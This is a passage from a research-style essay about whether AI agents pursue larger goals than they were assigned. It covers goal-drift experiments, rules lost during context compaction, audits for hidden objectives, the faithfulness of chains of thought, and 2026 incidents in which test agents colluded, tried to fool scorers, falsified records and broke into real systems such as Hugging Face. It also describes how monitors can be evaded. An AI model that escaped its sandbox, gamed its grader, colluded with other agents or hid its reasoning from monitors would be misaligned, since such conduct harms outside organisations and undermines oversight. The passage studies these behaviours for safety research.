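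The agents drifted in both directions, so these results don't suggest a hidden preference for money. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing how the agent could help pension funds. An agent that gives in to such a message may be trying to satisfy the people it works for.

### Failing to let go

A second experiment is closer to the worry about ambition. Arike and colleagues gave the agent the goal of reducing emissions, but told it to maximise profit first as a means to that goal, then switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. An agent that kept maximising profit after that point would be treating an instrumental goal as a final one, which the researchers call intrinsification. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers then scored the agent's behaviour over the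 next ten quarters.

The agent could fail here by buying more of the profitable stocks, which is drift by action. It could also fail by keeping the ones it already had, which is drift by omission:

drift by omission = profit-stock share at the end − same share in the baseline

It had explicit instructions to sell these stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs and drifted slightly by omission, and only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of seeking profit, even without pressure. Haiku hardly drifted by action, but the longer it had sought profit, the more of the old stocks it kept. Drift by omission was consistently larger than drift by action.

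Drift by omission matters for a confined AI because it leaves no suspicious action in the log. If an agent acquires a second computer for one task and doesn't give it up afterwards, a monitor that looks only for forbidden actions won't notice the drift. Developers need to record what the agent still holds as well as what it does.

Habit is a more likely cause of the drift than greed. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. The models seemed to be copying whatever pattern their history contained. However, most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call this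 evidence only suggestive.

### Catching drift from another agent

Newer models are much harder to push off course. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the last two with and without extended reasoning. GPT-4o mini served as a comparison. They scored each quarter by how the agent's money was divided at that point:

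drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with all of it in the wrong stocks scores 1. Because the score depends only on the agent's current holdings, an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, drift stayed at about 0 for every model except GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and gave them its whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. A developer who hands a long job from a weak model to a strong one could therefore pass on the weak model's errors.

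Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal-switching experiment, so agents first had to reduce emissions and then seek profit. In the longest version, after taking over from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to 0 within ten quarters. Most of the others invested their new money correctly but didn't sell the old environmental stocks. Those stocks were less profitable, so a growing desire for money can't explain why the agents kept them.

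In another test, the researchers edited the agent's instructions after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept seeking profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal.

Some apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding of the instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't make clear that its budget included the stocks it already held, and stopped drifting once they did. A model's tendency to obey its developer over its user didn't predict drift well. Qwen3-235B was among the better models in a direct test of this tendency, yet it drifted easily after taking over.

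Finally, they tried a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. The newer models recovered better here, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. The researchers ran each of these experiments only five times, compared with ten for the stock trading. A drift score measures only departure from the assignment, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this emergency room.

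### When a summary drops the rules

An agent can also lose part of its assignment when the harness replaces its history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Suppose a vending agent learns on day 20 that its landlord allows only one machine. A summary on day 60 might cover the stock, prices and suppliers but omit the landlord's rule because nothing has depended on it for weeks. The next summary draws on the last one, so it will lack the rule too unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

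If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the rule has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries and a 13% chance of surviving 40. The goal "Make as much money as possible" is more likely to survive, because it matters to nearly every decision. The agent could then order a second machine in good faith. Its goal would be unchanged, but it would look more ambitious because it had lost a limit on how to pursue it.

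Some indirect evidence suggests that compaction matters. On its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as much reasoning text as on the setting below, compacted its history more than twice as often, and made much less money. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot more, but *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* doesn't link this suspected forgetting to any broken rule.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games with and without ordinary code that stored their plan outside the model. Agents with the store never abandoned the plan, while those without it did so at essentially every point measured. Arjmandi ran each condition three times on a single game, and the measure was undefined for one of the runs without the store. No agent completed a level.

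Another problem is that Arjmandi scored the agents without a store against the plan that the full system would have made. Those agents never saw that plan, so it is hardly surprising that they didn't follow it. The experiment shows that the store guided the agents' actions, but it is weak evidence about how agents forget a rule they once knew.

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the original assignment, and any rules added later, outside the text that the model summarises. They should also save every summary so that, when an agent exceeds its assignment, they can check whether the relevant rule was still in its context.

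### A larger aim or a mess

An agent that emails the FBI about a $2 fee is hardly pursuing a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail in this way, by taking actions that further no goal, or by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended.

They separate a model's errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the usual version for numerical results,

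average squared error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of an agent's total error that comes from variance. Suppose a coin-collecting agent has to leave ten coins in a vault. One agent always leaves seven, as though it had a different goal. Its squared error is 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another leaves seven half the time and thirteen the other half. It doesn't behave as though it had a different goal, since its average is ten. Its squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

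Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that making models larger probably won't eliminate incoherence by itself. These findings count somewhat against the idea that an agent becomes steadily more single-minded over a long run. They also fit the original Vending-Bench results, where the same model could make a good profit in one run and sell nothing in the next.

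A rise in incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

An agent with a constant aim can also produce variable results. Suppose the collector tries to break out of its rooms in every run and succeeds one time in ten. If we score an escape as 1 and the intended result, staying inside, as 0, squared bias is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. Incoherence is then 90%, even though the agent's aim never changed. To find the aim, researchers would have to score what the agent attempted as well as what it achieved.

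An agent that breaks things at random can still do harm, since it may breach its sandbox. But it would be unlikely to then work consistently towards the same end for months.

### Agents that evolve without a goal

All of these agents started with an assignment. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute instead let simulated agents evolve without one. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents receive no reward or training signal. Those that find enough food and water reproduce, and their offspring inherit the network with random changes.

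The researchers varied what the agents could sense and how large their world was. Where food and water were far apart, agents with an internal compass evolved to make long trips from the sea to the land and back. Some agents also evolved the ability to fight their neighbours for resources.

Larger worlds made such behaviour more reliable. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) explains that useful behaviours sometimes appeared in small worlds but could easily die out after an early accident or a harmful mutation. Larger populations had time to recover. Bejjani and colleagues found that some behaviours appeared only when the world and the population were large enough.

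Over generations, the agents in the larger worlds came to travel further and take more from each other, which an observer might call becoming more ambitious, but no single agent enlarged its aims. A long trip also doesn't show that an agent planned it, because a small network can follow a compass without representing where it will end up. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that one trained model would pursue larger aims if somebody moved it into a larger simulation.

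If developers run thousands of agents in a large world and repeatedly copy the ones that last longest, they may select for gathering and defending resources, even though nobody assigned the agents either goal.

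## Telling a changed goal from a growth in ability

When the coin collector leaves coins on the floor to work on a locked door, a log of one run usually fits several explanations. The collector may now have better ways to pursue the same goal, its goal may have been broad all along, training may have changed its goal, it may have been given a larger task, or it may have lost track of its task. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by running the collector again with only one thing changed.

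### The same model with larger opportunities

Researchers can most easily change what the model can reach. They could unlock a second building for the collector, or leave a network connection open, while keeping the model and its instructions the same. Any difference in behaviour then can't come from further training or a larger assignment. Repeating the run helps to rule out confusion, since a confused agent will often do something different each time, though some mistakes are consistent.

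This leaves two explanations. The collector may have the same narrow goal but better options, or its goal may always have been broad. Researchers can tell these apart by controlling when the opportunity becomes useful. If the second building holds coins that the collector can fetch before the run ends, either goal would lead it there. If the building holds only keys that work in the next run, a collector whose goal covers only this run has no reason to go.

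It can be hard to tell whether the model thinks it is allowed to use the opportunity, and this can greatly affect what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

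Astra had much the same opportunity in both versions, so a developer who had left the connection on and counted attacks would mostly have measured how Astra interprets instructions that don't say what is allowed. But Astra wasn't just failing to think about permission. In a subset of runs likely to produce such behaviour, its reasoning always considered what was in scope, and it often went ahead anyway. The attacks could have helped with the assigned challenge, so a larger aim isn't needed to explain them. Astra also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

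### A stronger model with the same opportunities

Researchers can instead keep the surroundings and instructions fixed and swap in a stronger model. If the stronger model does more, a larger assignment can't be the reason. But two models nearly always differ in training as well as ability, so the stronger one may have a different goal or may just be better at pursuing the same one.

In an unusually large comparison of this kind, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work. It gave both models each conversation up to the final turn and had them produce that turn, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. Apollo Research found a bigger difference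 in a simulated research task, where Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

These results count against the idea that a more capable model will always overstep more. They are weaker evidence that Astra has smaller aims. OpenAI had changed Astra's training to improve its alignment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but the models could have suspected a test in the remaining tasks without writing it down.

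The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's was less likely to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour. A model also has little room to pursue a long plan in a single turn. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests and saw high rates of evaluation awareness, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

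A cleaner comparison would vary ability without changing the model, for example by taking away the collector's notes or giving it less time to reason. If the collector works on the door only when it has notes, the notes made the difference, and its goal need not have changed. But the goal might still be broad, since the notes could have made a long-standing aim feasible for the first time.

### The same model before and after further training

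Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a late checkpoint works on the door and an early one leaves it alone, with the same instructions and surroundings, then training caused the difference. Training could have changed the goal, but it also usually improves skill and adds knowledge, so the early checkpoint might have had the same goal but lacked the ability to pursue it.

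*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two motives produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

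They used an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each version then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

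The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, respectively. The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Both versions of a checkpoint started with the same skills, so the difference between them probably comes from what they learned about the grader. The late checkpoint might still have been better at learning from any document. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against this from 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers when their preferences conflicted, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict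 was between other parties.

This is fairly strong evidence that training changed what the model responds to, although the trend varied between evaluations and comes from one training run. It doesn't show that the model's aims became larger. Højmark and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The first kind of model might care about nothing beyond the current episode. Some models also recognised the set-up as a test and sided with users because they expected a grader to reward that.

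### Reward now or influence later

Researchers could test whether a model's goal extends beyond the current run by giving it a choice. Suppose the collector can take 12 coins in this run or give them up for a master key that works only in later runs. Having better ways to pursue a goal limited to this run can't explain choosing the key, because the key does nothing before the run ends. Being assigned a larger task can't explain it either if the instructions mention only this run.

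Varying the key's price would help to rule out confusion. A collector that gives up 2 coins for the key but not 200 is apparently weighing the key against the coins, which a confused collector would be unlikely to do consistently. The choice can't show whether the goal was broad from the start or became broad in training. To find that out, researchers would also have to offer the choice to earlier checkpoints that understood what the key does.

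Existing tests of patience only partly help to tell a changed goal from a growth in ability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports how often 30 models chose a long-term option as its reward grew. GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time when it was worth $100,000 and every time when it was worth $300,000. Most of the other models barely changed, because they already chose it nearly always or nearly never. GPT-5.4 seems to have compared the amounts, while a model that picks the later option whatever the reward may be following a simple rule in favour of patience. But the choice was about money, so it doesn't show what a model would give up for lasting influence of its own.

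A model may also pick whatever it thinks the person asking would approve of. A far-sighted model that suspects it is being tested has the same reason to take the coins as it would have to hide a long-term goal in training. Choosing the key is therefore more informative than choosing the coins.

### Why conduct fits many goals

Even if researchers ran all of these comparisons thousands of times, they would need to assume something about how the agent plans before they could infer its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this while discussing human preferences, but the mathematics applies to other agents too. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

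behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only an agent's behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A collector standing at a locked door may want it open and be planning well, want the coins on the floor and be planning badly, or want the door to stay shut and reliably choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Further observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

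Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we have a sensible account of the collector, with a reward function and a planner. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner do whatever it would have done with the signs the other way round, we get the same behaviour from the opposite goal:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This account takes only slightly longer to write down than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd accounts are among the simplest, such as one in which the agent values nothing and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless. They also argue, less formally, that the accounts people find reasonable are more complicated than these.

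They conclude that people must share assumptions about one another's planning, or they could never agree on what someone wants. Researchers can at least gather evidence for such assumptions about an AI. If the collector opens locks skilfully when told to fetch the coins behind them, bad planning is unlikely to explain why it spends hours at another lock. This reasoning assumes that its skill carries over from one lock to the other, which is plausible but cannot be proved from its behaviour. So behaviour can make one goal much more credible than another, but it cannot settle the question alone.

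### Offering the AI what it might want

Researchers often try to expose a hidden goal with a trap, such as a fake chance to escape, but capable models may recognise traps. Carlsmith discusses an alternative he calls an "honest test", crediting an idea of Holden Karnofsky's. The researchers tell the model the truth about its options and arrange them so that revealing its real goal is its best option.

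This works well on a model whose only goal is reward in the current episode. Researchers can put it in an episode where dishonest behaviour really will earn more reward, and give it good evidence of this. It has nothing to gain by holding back, since its goal doesn't include reward in later episodes. The researchers then know that the model is misaligned, what its goal is, and which incentives it will respond to.

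A model that cares about something else within the episode, such as satisfying its curiosity, is also easy to detect. Carlsmith expects it to follow its curiosity even when it knows it will be penalised, because any change training makes to its goal comes too late to matter to it.

A model with long-term aims is harder to test, partly because nobody knows what to offer it. Carlsmith suggests giving it a secure set of computers to use as it likes, to see what it does with them. But it might want something those computers can't provide. Even if the offer appeals, waiting may be worth more. Suppose a patient collector thinks it has a 5% chance of eventually escaping and getting 10,000 coins, and that revealing its goal would end that chance. Waiting is worth 500 coins to it, so an honest offer of 100 won't get it to reveal its goal, but an offer of 600 might.

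The model also has to believe the offer, which is harder if researchers have deceived it elsewhere. The deliberately false documents about graders were useful for measuring what o3 responds to, but if a developer relies heavily on such methods, later models may doubt a truthful offer.

Honest tests also bear on whether ability has really grown. If researchers can check whether a task has been done, a model that wants reward in that episode has a strong incentive to do its best. A model with longer-term aims might deliberately do badly on some tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. A jump in its measured ability could then mean that it has stopped hiding what it could already do. Carlsmith adds that such a model might avoid any misconduct, including sandbagging, until it is very sure that nobody will catch it. It would then look much like a model with harmless aims, and passing an honest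 test would be weak evidence that its aims were harmless.

### Searching for a hidden goal that researchers planted

Auditors can examine a model more closely than an ordinary test allows by questioning it in unusual ways or reading its internal activity. To test how well this works, researchers plant something in a model and have auditors search for it. Later audits have borrowed some techniques from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). With one technique, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal knowledge the model has learned to hide when answering.

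*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other techniques on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess to it.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best, at 58.0%, when another model helped it write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. With similar help, it succeeded 53.2% of the time when it had the audited model write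 the user's messages.

Tools that read or alter the models' internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence in a separate test without helping the auditor. In some cases the auditor rarely used the tool. In others it couldn't tell useful output from noise or failed to turn clues into the right guess.

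We can't infer from these rates how often an audit would find a larger aim in a real model. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the auditor always made ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on ordinary models. Behaviours like flattery also show up in everyday answers, while an aim that a model acts on only when a rare opportunity arises would leave an auditor much less evidence. However, a developer can use better auditors than Claude Haiku 4.5 and search the model's training records. A clean audit is some evidence against a hidden aim, but the benchmark results don't justify treating it as close to proof.

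### How reliable written reasoning is

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this text can mislead, and no single test catches all three. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Writing may help the model compute something that the words don't describe. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words.

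OpenAI saw something like the invented justification in Astra. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, but the grounds in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in only 30% to 32%. The models therefore acted on this motive at least some of the time without writing it down.

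Written reasoning has also become less informative in some of the newest models. OpenAI reports that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning. Most of this decline comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out information a monitor needs, and in several tests the decline largely disappeared when Astra wrote more. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

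Astra also has much more control over how it writes its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. When users told models how to write their reasoning, for example only in lower case, and the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but saw no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. A plan that requires a lot of written reasoning may therefore remain visible for now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless says the results show the importance of also auditing models by other means.

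Davies and Bearman report that other companies have noticed similar problems. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, but that its reasoning is still legible. None of the three companies publishes all the measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, and their tests differ too much to compare easily.

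Even a faithful account helps only if its reader can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models label other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was also given the code and the correct answers. For one model's analyses, the jury's labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

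In a second study, a monitor detected when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so this doesn't show that the reasoning was accurate or even useful. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers need separate evidence that reasoning is faithful and that a monitor can use it.

If a confined AI's written reasoning mentions no larger aim, that is therefore weak evidence that the AI has none, especially if it writes little or can do the task without writing.

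### Combining the evidence

Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that the collector has a larger aim than its assigned one, and puts it through a test. A modest collector passes 98% of the time and fails the rest by accident. If an ambitious one passes with probability s, the developer's estimate after a pass should be

0.05 × s / (0.05 × s + 0.95 × 0.98)

The result depends heavily on how often an ambitious collector would recognise the test and behave well because of it.

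| Chance that an ambitious collector passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 80% | 4.1% | 34% |
| 98% | 5% | 5% |

If an ambitious collector passes 80% of the time, a single pass hardly changes the estimate. Ten passes would lower the estimate to about 0.7% if they were independent. But a collector that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again. If it recognises the test either every time or never, the nine passes after the first add no evidence.

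Now suppose the developer's estimate that the collector is ambitious is 4.1% after one pass. Then, in an ordinary run, the collector gives up two coins to spend its last minute getting a key that works only in the next run. Suppose an ambitious collector would do this 20% of the time and a modest one would do it by mistake 1% of the time. The estimate rises to about 46%, so this one action outweighs the earlier pass.

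The developer then orders an audit. If the audit would detect a larger aim half the time when one exists, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 30%. The estimate should fall less if whatever helped the collector pass the test would also help it deceive the auditor. A note in the collector's reasoning that the key is for the next run would make an accident much less likely and so raise the estimate, but the absence of such a note should barely change it.

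To find out where a larger aim came from, the developer could check that an earlier checkpoint can open such locks, then give it the same notes about the key and put it in the same position. If it gathers the two coins instead of getting the key, later training probably changed the goal. If it gets the key, as the later model did, the goal was probably already broad before that training began.

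## Judging the cases of 2026 in which agents acted outside their tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during similar tests. Nobody designed these events to distinguish between explanations, but the agents left long records of what they did and what they wrote while doing it.

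### What OpenAI's agents were after

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the flag can't be retrieved this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages they all used. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging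 Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. Like a coin collector in a room with no coins, they had nothing to lose by trying something else.

Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which an agent could have submitted for a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent most of the next few days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI ran no such check.

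The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scoring. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of earlier runs that showed how the scorer worked. One agent found working login details on 10 July and a way into the company's servers early the next morning. Hundreds of other agents then stopped what they were doing and helped.

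In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. When all the motives each agent expressed were counted, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records. Fortune was therefore partly right, but answers were little use to an agent that already had the flag and thought submitting it was unsafe.

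### Whether they wanted more than the task needed

The agents reached well beyond their sandbox for a very narrow aim, to pass a test. The instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect this if the test can't be passed honestly and outside access seems likely to help.

Some agents also collected access without a clear plan for using it. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in shared computing resources or login details, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. By 13 July, the group had administrator credentials for the software store, but Wijk and colleagues don't know what, if anything, the agents used them for.

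There are also signs that this interest depended on the test. The agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped to find a link between Hugging Face and the programs it wanted to replace. It seemed to lose interest when others found none, though its run ended soon afterwards and may simply have expired. When Hugging Face shut the intruders out, one of the remaining agents considered creating new login details but decided to wait.

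Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because something outside the group shut them down. We therefore can't tell whether they would have left Hugging Face alone once they had beaten the scorer.

### Helping the group at their own expense

A wish to pass their own test can't easily explain why a few agents risked or gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Some set up programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Others tried to crash their own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it, although they would almost certainly fail if it didn't.

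This resembles the collector giving up coins for a key that works only in later runs, which would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal. The agents also weighed what they might lose, which a confused agent would be unlikely to do. The agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer built a riskier version, then removed it minutes before submitting. It estimated that this version had less than a 5% chance of being needed and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task.

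However, many volunteers had less to lose than it seems. Some had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it, and others were near the end of their run's computing budget. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

The volunteers may also have been following instructions. The organiser sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents claimed jobs, told one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that these models had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. If that training rewarded a group for its joint result, the episode, in Carlsmith's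 sense, may have covered several agents' runs. In that case, an agent that helped another after its own run ended would not need a goal that extends past the episode.

The explanation that the agent was given a larger task therefore fits well, although the task came from another agent. The agent began by trying to get one flag and ended up working to get flags for hundreds of other agents. Its aim grew in extent but was still about passing the test.

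The aim also outlasted many of the agents. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which became the organiser. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents had used the same software store to communicate in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several such signs, and that its agents also got into other outside systems. None of this required a single agent to keep a goal for months, because later agents could take up a plan from the notes of earlier ones.

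### What remains uncertain about their motives

Neither misunderstanding the rules nor losing track of the task explains the attack well. Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and none that concluded it was allowed. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it anyway. One refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried.

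The percentages for motives are less reliable. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, produced them by classifying the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they warn that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. Agents had also falsified actions in about 7% of the records, although the cases found were small and obvious tests.

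The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the following week, when, according to OpenAI, agents broke further into the company's own systems. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model, so the investigators couldn't run it again to compare it with earlier versions and check whether training had changed its goal.

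OpenAI says the internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the internal model accounted for nearly all the agents involved. We would need to know how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched with similar tasks and budgets before attributing that difference to persistence. If 95% of the copies with impossible tasks were of the internal model, the two models might have been equally willing to act outside their tests.

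The agents most likely found better options for achieving the goal they were given, then adopted a larger version of that goal from one another. The records don't rule out a broader goal, but the investigators describe nothing that only a broader goal would explain.

### Whether Anthropic's models thought their targets were simulated

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. It later found a fourth, and a much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside company. The instructions included a false statement that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits.

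In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. The models had described their targets in different ways.

| Model | What it usually wrote about its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out while it prepared another attack |
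| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

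The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox just as often. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

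Mythos 5 seems to have held its belief in the simulation partly because the belief let it continue. Tools for reading the model's internal activity weakly supported this interpretation. If the model had attacked only because of that belief, weakening the belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

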